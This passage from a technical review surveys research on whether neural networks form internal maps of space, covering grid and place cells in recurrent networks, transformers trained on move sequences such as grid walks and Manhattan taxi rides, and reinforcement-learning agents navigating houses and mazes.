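They report that this normalization was crucial for hexagonal patterns in both linear and nonlinear recurrent networks. The place cells in their model have plain Gaussian fields, so the hexagons don't depend on a negative surround. But the researchers divided the units into modules in advance and gave each module its own scale. *Hexagons all the way down* reports that objectives of this kind have improved the quality of grid patterns, and that one earlier model achieved 100% grid-like units. The paper also describes the link between grid cells and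 path integration in the early models as weak.

The torus of three waves meets the condition. If v contains one unit vector for each wave's phase, a small movement d in any direction changes v by a squared distance of about 1.5k²‖d‖², where k is the length of the wave vectors. Two waves at right angles also meet it, with a squared distance of about k²‖d‖², so the condition doesn't by itself exclude square grids. The two arrangements differ for larger steps, because the straight-line distance between two points on a circle is shorter than the arc between them. The leading term of this shortfall is the same in every direction in the hexagonal arrangement, but in the square arrangement it is twice as large along a wave as along the diagonal.

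The condition also provides a comparison between rightward and forward movements, which the simulated arm lacked. Here the network receives the lengths of movements in every direction in the same unit, and the normalization preserves that unit in the activity. All these networks had consistent actions, but the regular metric came from an explicit constraint.

### Binding letters to places

The letter-scene network of Ventura and colleagues also receives displacements, but it never has to output a position. Each scene contains four to six letters at random points in a square, and the sequence starts with the letter in the centre. At every step, the network receives a displacement, similar to a saccade (a quick eye movement), and has to predict the letter it leads to. Letters can repeat, and training always uses new scenes, so the network can't rely on a remembered layout. In new scenes, its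 accuracy rises for about 35 steps with its weights fixed.

Ventura and colleagues hypothesized that the network keeps a running position, stores the current letter under that position, adds the next displacement, and looks up the letter at the new position. If no letter is stored there yet, the network would have to guess.

The test for the running position used six letters placed at the corners and centre of a pentagon, with classifiers trained on the network's activity. In the first of the network's three layers, the classifiers identified both the current and the next position perfectly. They performed at chance on the position two steps ahead, about which the network had no information. The network received only displacements, so it must have combined them to obtain positions relative to the start. However, this result doesn't establish a flat map, because a classifier could identify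 six fixed places even if each had its own axis. The network's success on moves it had not yet made in a scene is stronger evidence that it combines displacements systematically.

Binding means that the network represents which letter is at which place, not just a set of letters and a set of places. Ventura and colleagues trained a classifier to identify letter and position together, then compared its accuracy with the product of the separate accuracies. If two classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be right 64% of the time. For letters paired with their own positions, joint accuracy exceeded the product in several layers. For letters paired with the position from the neighbouring time step, joint accuracy was little higher than the product or fell below it. This supports binding, but joint accuracy could also exceed the product if the separate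 classifiers tend to fail at the same moments. Errors about the same time step are more likely to coincide than errors about different ones, so the mismatched pairs don't fully exclude this explanation.

The interventions changed the scenes, not the activations. Replacing one letter after 35 steps did not affect predictions at the other positions. At the changed position, the network often predicted the old letter at first and gradually switched to the new one, whereas a simple lookup table would have overwritten the entry immediately. The network could also learn a letter added after either 35 or 100 steps, and it reached its best accuracy about 50 steps after the addition.

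In another test, "k" appeared at only one location during training, and no other letter appeared there. The trained network could still learn a "k" in the other three quadrants and a different letter at that location. This suggests that the network learned a general way of attaching letters to places rather than memorizing familiar pairs. None of these tests altered the decoded position inside the network, so the evidence that later computation depends on it is indirect.

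### Places without movement signals

*Time Makes Space* (Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2024) trains a recurrent autoencoder, a network with recurrent connections that learns to reproduce its own input. The network receives sensory signals but no velocity, displacement or action. A simulated agent wanders through a room in which many such signals vary smoothly from place to place, somewhat like overlapping smells. At each moment the network receives the signals at the agent's location, with some missing and noise added to the rest, and has to reconstruct the complete set. A penalty keeps the total activity of its hidden units low.

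With typical settings, about 10% of the hidden units were active, and about 80% of those responded mainly in one part of the room. Their activity carried at least 17 times as much information about location as the average input signal did. The same method produced three-dimensional firing fields when the agent moved freely in three dimensions.

Because the sensory signals vary smoothly with location, the inputs from a two-dimensional room form a curved, two-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs. A hidden unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in this space. If the boundary cuts off a bulge in the surface, the unit is active only for the inputs on that bulge, which come from neighbouring locations. These units are the most useful for reconstruction because they distinguish one part of the room from another. A unit whose activity rises steadily from one end of the room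 to the other would dominate the reconstruction over too large an area.

Wang and colleagues attribute the place fields to the continuity of experience over time. But their geometric explanation needs only signals that vary smoothly across space, and it applies first to units without recurrent connections. They predict that removing the recurrent connections would leave place fields intact but stop the network from restoring its old fields when it returns to a familiar room. The order of the observations may matter less to the shape than the paper's title suggests.

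The network also represented different rooms with distinct patterns of activity. After repeated training in 20 rooms, the correlation between activity on successive visits to the same room averaged 0.71, against 0.16 for different rooms. This shows that the maps were stable, but not that they had a regular metric. Overlap between local firing fields preserves information about which places are close together, but once two places are too far apart to share any active units, the difference between their activity patterns no longer reflects the distance between them.

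Smooth signals make neighbouring places similar from the start. The clone-structured causal graph in Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), *Space is a latent sequence*, instead receives discrete symbols, which don't indicate which places are close together, and many places produce the same symbol. It is a probabilistic model, not a neural network trained by gradient descent. Each observation has several hidden states, called clones, and the model learns which clone applies in which context.

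Suppose the sequences A–D–E, B–D–E and C–D–F occur. Observation D leads to E in two contexts and to F in the third, so the model needs one clone of D for the first two and another for the third. Actions aren't necessary for this, and an earlier version, the cloned hidden Markov model, doesn't use them. The spatial model of Raju and colleagues does. It learns the probability

P(z_n+1 | z_n, a_n)

of reaching hidden state z_n+1 from state z_n after action a_n. It is therefore a map learned without coordinates, but not without actions.

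In one test, the agent explored a room whose interior looked the same almost everywhere, using egocentric views and movements. The model recovered the layout and assigned four clones to each location, one for each direction the agent could face. When the agent explored four overlapping areas in separate episodes, the model joined them into one map, including a loop the agent had never travelled in full. The model could reuse the learned transitions in a new room with the same layout. After the agent had walked only around the edge of that room, the model found shortcuts through the unvisited middle.

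The result is a graph of which states each action connects. The graph captures topology, and the number of steps between states roughly measures distance, but the model does not represent straight lines or angles. For this reason, Raju and colleagues caution against overinterpreting place fields. Plotting a clone's activity on a floor plan shows a place field, but that activity depends on a sequence of observations and actions.

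### Maps with and without self-motion

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, trained networks to predict the next image with and without a constraint based on movement, then compared the networks' maps directly. For the constraint, a separate path integrator turned the agent's velocity into simulated place-cell activity. The main network had to match that activity from images alone, so after training it needed no movement signal. The training loss was the error in the predicted image plus a weighted mismatch between the two position codes.

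The experiments used three worlds in the video game Minecraft. One had two identical-looking rooms, another had changing light and a moving minecart, and the third was a landscape with a forest, a cave and a river. The constraint reduced the error of a position decoder by 14.1%, 5.1% and 16.0% respectively. It also generally improved how well the network's activity preserved which places were neighbours, although not always for the very closest ones. On a robot that had to find the nearest landmark, the constrained network succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the unconstrained one in 4. This result is suggestive, but the sample is small.

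Much simpler movement signals improved image prediction just as much:

| Reduction in next-image error | Identical rooms | Changing indoor scene | Forest, cave and river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity only | 43.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Conventional path integrator | 42.1% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Full constraint | 41.8% | 14.0% | 14.7% |

Only the full constraint, which used a path integrator with spiking units and adjustable thresholds, reduced the position error in all three worlds. Velocity alone and the conventional path integrator increased it in some cases. The full constraint also supplied more than movement information, because Yu and colleagues had trained its path integrator to reproduce the place-cell activity at the agent's true positions. That training may partly explain the better maps. Velocity alone is the cleaner test of self-motion, and its effect on the map was less consistent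 than its effect on prediction.

The unconstrained networks still encoded position, so self-motion improved these maps but wasn't necessary. It affected prediction most in the identical rooms, where an image reveals least about location. Other tasks require movement signals. Without velocities, Cueva and Wei's networks could not have calculated position, and the letter-scene network could not have predicted the next letter. Whether a network needs its actions as input therefore depends on how much its other inputs reveal about location.

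Reliable action effects in the data may still matter. Wang and colleagues' network received no actions, but its agent moved continuously through an unchanging room, so each movement from a given place had the same effect on the underlying signals. They predict that place fields would break down if those signals changed rapidly as the agent moved. However, the simulated arm formed a rough map while its room kept moving, which suggests that some spatial order could survive even then.

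## Transformers trained on sequences of moves

Researchers have also trained transformers on sequences of moves, with little or no sensory input. The tokens are moves in a board game, steps on a grid or turns on a taxi ride, and the network learns to predict the next one. It never receives a picture of the board or a map of the city, so any internal map must come from the order of the moves.

### Boards and mazes

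The best-known early case is Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the activations of a transformer trained on lists of legal moves, and that later work did the same with linear probes. Researchers could also change the moves the network predicted by editing its internal representation of the board. Experiments with chess gave similar results. These probes identify what occupies each square, so they show that the network keeps track of the board, but not that it represents neighbouring squares as close together.

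Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, looked at spatial order more directly. Their transformers received a maze as text (a shuffled list of connections between cells, a start and a target) and had to write out the shortest path cell by cell. Linear probes on a single token's activations recovered the layout of the whole maze. Cells a short way apart on the grid also tended to have similar learned vectors. The tokens name places instead of moves, and the listed connections always join adjacent cells, which may have been enough to produce this spatial order.

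### Belief states in a triangle

In Othello, the legal continuations of a game depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so together these are a sufficient statistic for predicting legal moves.

Often the past doesn't settle which state a process is in. The sufficient statistic is then a belief state, which lists the probability of each possible state given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent such lists. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one given state to another. After token x, the new belief is

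η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Suppose the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. Before any token, each state has probability ⅓. After A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second A changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), whereas a B changes it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The order matters, because B followed by A gives (0.51, 0.32, 0.17).

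Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one of the three possibilities. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards one corner, and the next token does the same to that copy. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal in advance, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The projected activations closely matched the predicted pattern.

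To test whether the match was an artefact of projecting many dimensions onto a target shape, they reassigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs and fitted the map again. The points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

A belief state contains more than the next token's probabilities. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. To test whether transformers preserve such distinctions, they used a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the two are equal. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token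 probabilities. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

This structure appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. The last layer needs to supply only the next token's probabilities, so it can lose distinctions that don't affect them.

A good probe score can also overstate what a network has learned about a process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests this on more realistic data, using a model trained on text generated under eight hidden states. A linear map could recover the belief over those states from the model's activations. But the R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had encountered the eight states just as often, and the paper attributes that margin to knowledge of how one state constrains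 the next. Most of the score could therefore come from recognizing the current state. A network might also predict from only the last few tokens, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses such predictors as baselines.

### How attention approximates the update

The formula for belief states processes tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. For each position, an attention head adds up vectors from that position and earlier ones, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A small network, the MLP, then transforms the result at each position separately. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how these parts produce the fractal.

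In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 with the probabilities above, the vectors that the head adds up pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one corner per token. The weight on a token n places back was roughly proportional to 0.55ⁿ, whatever the token was. The influence of the process's old state decays at the same rate, since each step multiplies it by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, here 0.15.

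The head therefore starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token. After two A's, these corrections give state A a probability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After a long run of A's, they would give 0.93, while the correct belief levels off at 0.82, because another A adds little when state A is already likely. So the points after attention form a different fractal from the correct one, as Piotrowski and colleagues predicted from their equations. The MLP then moves the points into the correct fractal.

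If x is greater than ⅓, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence should change sign at every step. A single head can't do this, because its attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, while those with two heads solved the problem by giving the heads opposite signs. The theory of optimal prediction explains the final shape, but the shape halfway through the network also depends on what attention can compute.

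### Walks that must end at a set point

If a walker on a square grid is equally likely to move left, right, up or down at every step, its past moves don't help predict its next one. Representing the walker's position would therefore not help a network predict such walks, even though each move changes the position in a fixed way, with "left" always meaning one square to the left. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes position useful for prediction by fixing where each walk must end.

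In the basic version, the walker starts at the origin and must be back there after 20 steps, and all such walks are equally likely. The probability of a move is then the share of possible completions that begin with it. Those completions depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left, so the time t and the coordinates x and y are a sufficient statistic for the rest of the walk.

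Suppose the walker is at (2, 0) after 4 steps. The calculation is easiest with u = x + y and v = x − y, because every move changes each of them by exactly 1. Left lowers both and right raises both, while up raises u and lowers v, and down does the reverse. Both are now 2 and must be 0 after the remaining 16 steps, so 9 of those steps must lower u and 7 must raise it. Every order is equally likely, so the next step lowers u with probability 9/16. The same holds for v, independently, which gives

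- left: (9/16)² = 81/256, or about 0.32
- right: (7/16)² = 49/256, or about 0.19
- up and down: (9/16)(7/16) = 63/256, or about 0.25 each.

The pull towards the origin grows as time runs out. For example, a walker at (2, 0) with two steps left has to go left.

The study also includes walks that end at either (−4, 0) or (4, 0), and walks that return to the origin while avoiding four obstacles. It trained 36 small transformers with one or two layers on the opening moves of these walks. All came within about 0.015% of the lowest possible prediction error.

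### Shared coordinates, separate predictions

The geometry of the transformers' activations changed within a single layer. Right after the first attention step, the activations formed a coordinate system with axes x/t, y/t and log t. Linear probes for these quantities had an R² between 0.84 and 0.99 on held-out combinations of position and time. Near the output, the activations instead followed the probabilities of the next move, which is almost inevitable because the network computes those probabilities from its last activations by a linear map and a fixed normalization.

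The attention head computes the coordinates by averaging the vectors for all moves so far, with nearly equal weights. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. For the moves right, right, up and down, the vertical parts cancel and the average displacement is (½, 0), which is the position (2, 0) divided by 4 steps. The transformer recomputes this average at every step instead of keeping a running sum, as a recurrent path integrator does. Information about time comes from the vectors that encode each move's place in the sequence.

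The probe scores are weaker evidence for a learned map than they look. The coordinate x is the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left, so a linear function can compute it from counts of the moves. Even a head that averaged random vectors, one for each of the four moves, would preserve those counts, so reading position from the average is trivial by Li and colleagues' criteria for world models.

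The reverse fit, which predicts the activations from the three coordinates, is more informative. Its R² was between 0.86 and 0.99, so the activations contained little besides those coordinates. Four random vectors, one for each move, would also have preserved how many moves were horizontal and how many were vertical, which is irrelevant to the rest of the walk. Training largely removed that information by giving opposite moves vectors that point in opposite directions.

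The axes are x/t and y/t, where t is the number of steps, so the scale shrinks with each step and the result is not quite a map of the grid. The point (2, 0), for example, has a first coordinate of 1 after two steps and ½ after four.

Networks trained on the three kinds of walk learned nearly the same coordinate system. The linear CKA similarity between well-trained networks was 0.95 to 0.97, although it fell as low as 0.72 in comparisons with one-layer networks trained on obstacles. The networks became less similar after the MLP, with similarity between those trained on basic walks and the one-layer obstacle networks, for example, falling from 0.82 to 0.43. The networks therefore represented the walker's position in similar ways, then converted it into predictions that depended on the endpoint and the obstacles.

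The obstacles also allow a test like the one with shared next-token probabilities. They are at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0), so a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only go up or down, with the same probabilities at all three positions. The futures after that move differ. The coordinates still explained the post-attention activations well, so the networks represented the three positions differently.

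The surplus detail in the transformer's representation may come from how its head averages moves, rather than from next-move training making it represent the whole future. The head averages all the moves again at the next step, so the network doesn't need to have stored the walker's position at the current one. The average gives the position anyway, and the study attributes the surplus detail to the architecture.

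A recurrent network can't go back to the full list of moves, so it has to keep the three places apart. The study trained 60 such networks on the same walks. They predicted essentially as well as the transformers, except that the smallest ones did slightly worse on the obstacle walks. Probes could recover the coordinates from their activations, but the networks arranged this information differently from the transformers. The coordinates explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in the activations, and no stage of the computation isolated them.

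### Foraging and shortest paths on a small grid

The grid walkers' tokens are only moves. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) added names for the places. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", which describes a walk on a 4 by 4 grid. Every walk used new random names, so the network couldn't memorize where "cd" was and had to work out the layout from the directions.

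One network, the foraging model, learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second network received a walk that visited all 16 nodes exactly once and had to produce the shortest path between two of them. The researchers then further trained a copy of the second network with partial random walks as context.

In the foraging model, a linear probe for a node's coordinates had an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and 0.93 in layer 8. The probe's directions for x and y were almost perpendicular. Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether the model had finished using the direction words by layer 8. They set the activations of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, then had the model complete a loop and name the starting node. With loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was close to zero when the tokens were zeroed in the early layers and 100% when they were zeroed at layer 8 or later.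 By layer 8, the other tokens held everything the model needed from the directions.

The model solved shorter problems in fewer layers. For a move out and straight back, it reached 100% accuracy by layer 2, where it could use heads in layer 1 that attend to the node before last. A similar shortcut may explain why its accuracy varied with the number of steps in context. Accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, when the model strongly favoured reversing its last move, then dropped to 71% at around 11 steps and rose above 96% beyond 30.

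The shortest-path model was always right on its own task but had no such map. It gave nearly the same representation to nodes that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. Zeroing the direction tokens hurt its performance in every layer, and it recovered only gradually towards the last layers. On a 5 by 5 grid, it found 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite one, while the foraging model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on grids of that size. Further training on random walks improved the shortest-path model's accuracy on larger grids, but it still depended on the direction tokens.

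The foraging and shortest-path models differed in both data and task, although Baumgartner and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the data. The foraging model learned from every token of its random walks, which repeatedly return to earlier nodes. To name such a node, the model has to recognize that a new sequence of moves leads back to it. The shortest-path models learned only from the path at the end of each sequence, and the original one's context never contained the same node twice. The advantage of foraging may therefore come from these repeated returns rather than from exploration itself.

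### A street map learned from turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The models almost always predicted a legal turn, but Vafa and colleagues argued that this is weak evidence that the models had learned a map. They gave the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A player who knows nothing about the board can pick a column at random and still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

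They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. Even their best model, trained on random walks, passed this test only about half the time. The map they reconstructed from its rides contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

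In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. Using the resulting vectors, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A linear map from these vectors to latitude and longitude had an R² of 0.988 on intersections left out of the fit, compared with 0.534 for an untrained network.

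They also tested whether the model uses the vectors. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then predicted the correct move from the new intersection. It never predicted that move without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the vectors of random intersections.

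The errors that Vafa and colleagues found came mostly from the model losing track of the taxi's place on the map. The model stores 4,516 intersection vectors in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. On unusually long rides, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for an overlapping intersection can replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct vector after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The second score is still well below 1, so the correction doesn't fix every failure.

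The kind of ride made a large difference to what the models learned:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection predicted from current one and move | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Score for accepting the same continuations | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
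| Success with frequent forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The random-walk model was trained on almost 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, which may explain some of the difference between them. But the model trained on noisy shortest paths (shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances) was hardly any better than the shortest-path model, despite having 14 times as many tokens and a much larger network. The type of route therefore probably matters apart from the amount of data. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

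Every turn in all three sets of rides had a deterministic effect. Random walks add variety because they reach the same intersection by many routes and leave it in many directions. A model that represents the intersection can reuse what it has learned across all these routes. On shortest paths, the taxi never doubles back, and a few regularities of efficient routes may be enough to predict the next turn.

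### Places grouped by their exits

The random-walk model's activations contain a map, but overall they are not arranged like one. A flat map needs only two dimensions, whereas capturing 90% of the variation among the intersection vectors takes 244. The strongest pattern that Beckmann and colleagues report in the angles between the vectors reflects which moves are legal at each intersection. When they grouped the intersections by legal moves, 91% of the vectors were closest in direction to the average of their own group. Closeness on the map had a weaker effect.

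The foraging model of Baumgartner and colleagues had a similar arrangement in its last two layers. The middle layers had a clear grid, but the last two had clusters, with all four central nodes in one cluster and edge nodes grouped by the directions they shared. One would expect this from training on the next token, because the model should make similar predictions at any two places with the same exits. In a smaller taxi model, the vectors encoded legal moves early in training and distinguished individual intersections only later.

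Some of the geography nevertheless affects where the taxi goes. The random-walk model represents the direction of the destination on a ring. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially fixed this direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a typical deviation of 18 degrees. The models trained on shortest paths also represent the direction this way, although they represent individual intersections poorly. Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the random-walk model uses the latitudes and longitudes that their linear map recovered.

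The training objective matters even when the moves stay the same. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models of equal size, both trained on random walks. One predicted only the next turn, and the other also predicted its own next latent state. A linear map for each move gave the correct next intersection 81.9% of the time in the first model and 94.8% in the second. Predicting turns alone produced most of the street network, but also training the model to predict how a move would change its activations made that network easier to read.

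## Agents trained by reward to find their way

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward when it does well, and training changes its network to increase that reward. When the reward is for reaching a goal, a map is useful only if it helps the agent get there, and a habit such as following the nearest wall might work almost as well. Unlike networks trained to output their own position, these agents could in principle succeed without representing space.

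### Crossing a house without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents to cross houses they couldn't see. At the start of each episode, the agent receives the goal's coordinates relative to its starting point. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Its only sensor measures its own motion without noise, giving its current position and heading relative to the start.

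The agent therefore doesn't have to add up its own movements, but it must still find the walls. It can detect a wall only when it tries to step forward and its position changes less than usual. A linear probe on the agent's memory, the 3,072 numbers that its recurrent network carries from step to step, identified collisions with 98% accuracy. Ten of those numbers were enough for 96%.

The agent trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. Its reward at each step was the decrease in its walking distance to the goal, minus a small time penalty. In buildings it had never visited, it reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Its path efficiency averaged 62.9%, where efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and failures count as zero. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46% on this measure, even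 with an oracle supplying the correct turn at each wall.

This performance depends on memory. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agent's memory to the current step, it almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. Performance also depends on training in a variety of buildings. Agents trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned its shortest paths but failed in every new building, although their actions were just as reliable.

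### Transplanting a memory

To find out what the memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues waited until an agent had reached its goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent. The second agent had to reach the same goal from the same starting point. It had the same design and sensors as the first but was trained separately, and it learned to use such memories during that training. Its path efficiency was 85.0%.

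Only part of the improvement over the donor's 62.9% came from the memory. Recipients that started with an empty memory had an efficiency of about 72%, about 13 points lower than those given a real one. Recipients given the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the donor's route also scored about 72%. About three of the nine points between 62.9% and 72% arise because the test excluded episodes in which the donor had failed. The 13-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the memory's contribution than the full improvement over the donor.

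The memory helped equally on the journey back from the goal to the start, so it holds more than a list of moves to repeat. In another version, the recipients had no position or heading input, only the transplanted memory and their own previous actions. After training with a more detailed reward, they often completed journeys of up to 5 metres, which requires some path integration.

The recipients took shorter routes partly by skipping the donor's excursions, detours that roughly looped back on themselves. Of 216 sampled episodes, 62% contained at least one excursion, and the excursions averaged 101 steps. The recipients also crossed floor that the donor had never visited. In episodes where the donor had been inefficient, the recipients were on average 0.32 metres from its path on the way to the goal and 0.55 metres on the way back.

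Wijmans and colleagues interpret these shortcuts as evidence of a map-like representation. But a single forward step is 0.25 metres, so most of the new ground the shortcuts cover could come from cutting corners. A memory of the route with its loops removed would explain much of the result. The donor's memory does seem to lose those loops, since decoders trained to recover its earlier positions were less accurate for excursions than for the rest of the route. An agent that only needs to reach its goal has little reason to remember dead ends, but forgetting them leaves any map incomplete.

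### How much of the floor plan is there?

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking places within 2.5 metres of its path as free or blocked. They scored the floor plans by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover together. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained agent.

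Training clearly added information about the layout, but the decoder was a nonlinear network that had also been trained on many buildings. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The second wall could come from the decoder's training, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory alone isn't enough for such predictions. Decoding the layout with a nonlinear network also doesn't show that the activations form a flat map.

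Results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Floor plans decoded from a trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than those from an untrained agent's on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives free and blocked areas equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows simpler solutions, so the agent has less need to build a map. If they are right, reliable actions can't be the whole explanation, because the sighted agents' actions were reliable too.

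The blind agents detect walls when a forward step fails to move them as it usually does. A successful step shows only that the floor ahead is free. But an agent can recognize a failed step only if it has learned what a successful one does.

### When reward was not enough to track position

The self-motion sensor gave the blind agents their position at every step. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that were not given their position. These agents foraged in an arena of 96 by 96 cells and saw only the 9 by 11 cells around them. They had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and their reward depended on keeping health, food, drink and energy above half their maximum values. In new arenas, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes.

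This behaviour suggests that they remembered where the patches were. In some experiments, however, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained the network to output its position relative to the start of the episode, minimizing the squared error of that output along with the usual loss. Those experiments therefore can't show that position tracking emerged from reward alone.

Without the auxiliary objective, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's inability to predict its position. A good sense of position would have helped these agents survive, yet training by reward apparently failed to produce one. Performance is also a poor measure of how easily position can be decoded, since removing about 90% of the network's connections left performance largely unchanged but in some cases made position easier to decode.

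### A stable route through a maze

Jin and Jia's maze agent sees the 3 by 3 block of cells around it in a 10 by 10 maze, where about 30% of the cells are obstacles. It does not receive its position and has no auxiliary objective. Its memory is a recurrent layer of 128 units. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and tries again, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts.

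Jin and Jia trained the network with an evolution strategy. In each generation, they made 100,000 slightly altered copies, tested them on 200 new mazes, and ranked them by the length of their final successful path. They then adjusted the network towards the highest-ranked copies. After about 8,000 generations, the agent could find short routes in most mazes and reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new ones.

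To analyse the trained agent, Jin and Jia treated its cell q and its hidden state h as one system. Once the agent has settled on a route, it walks the route, returns to the start and walks it again, so the pair (q, h) comes back to nearly the same values after some number of steps T. If nearby states are drawn towards this loop, it is a stable limit cycle. They tested this by making a small change δ₀ to the state and estimating the Lyapunov exponent λ in

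δ_t ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

A negative exponent means that a disturbance dies out, but the paper is inconsistent about how fast. Its text gives −0.1 to −0.4 as typical of stable cycles, while its plot for the trained network peaks near −0.004, compared with +0.028 for a random network. If these are rates per step, a disturbance halves in about 7 steps at −0.1 and about 170 steps at −0.004.

Jin and Jia then replaced the real observations with a fixed sequence recorded along a route and started the network from random hidden states. Some runs settled into the same loop, so it can recur without feedback from the maze. But they kept only the runs whose actions matched the original route, so the result doesn't show how strongly the loop attracts other states.

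A stable loop is evidence that the agent has learned a route, which need not involve a map. The loop may also explain the rings Jin and Jia found when they applied PCA to the hidden states, because an agent that repeats a closed route produces a closed curve in activation space whether or not its network represents direction on a ring.

### Comparing paths with hidden states

Jin and Jia next asked whether the hidden states reflected the shapes of the agent's paths. They converted each path into a grey image of 21 by 21 pixels that was brightest along the path and faded with distance from it, so that similar paths gave similar images. Canonical correlation analysis then finds weights a and b that maximize the correlation between

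a·h and b·r,

where h contains the 128 hidden activations and r the 441 pixel values. It goes on to find further pairs of weights, each giving values uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten correlations were all above 0.8.

As with linear probes, this many weights can produce a good fit by chance, and with fewer than 570 paths even unrelated data could correlate perfectly. The comparison with a random network is therefore essential, but the paper describes it in two ways. The text gives the random network's correlations as 0.1 to 0.2, while the description of the plot reports strong correlations in the first few pairs, then a rapid drop. In the plotted version, some activations were constrained to produce particular actions, so the first few correlations may mostly reflect that the hidden state determines the moves that make up the path.

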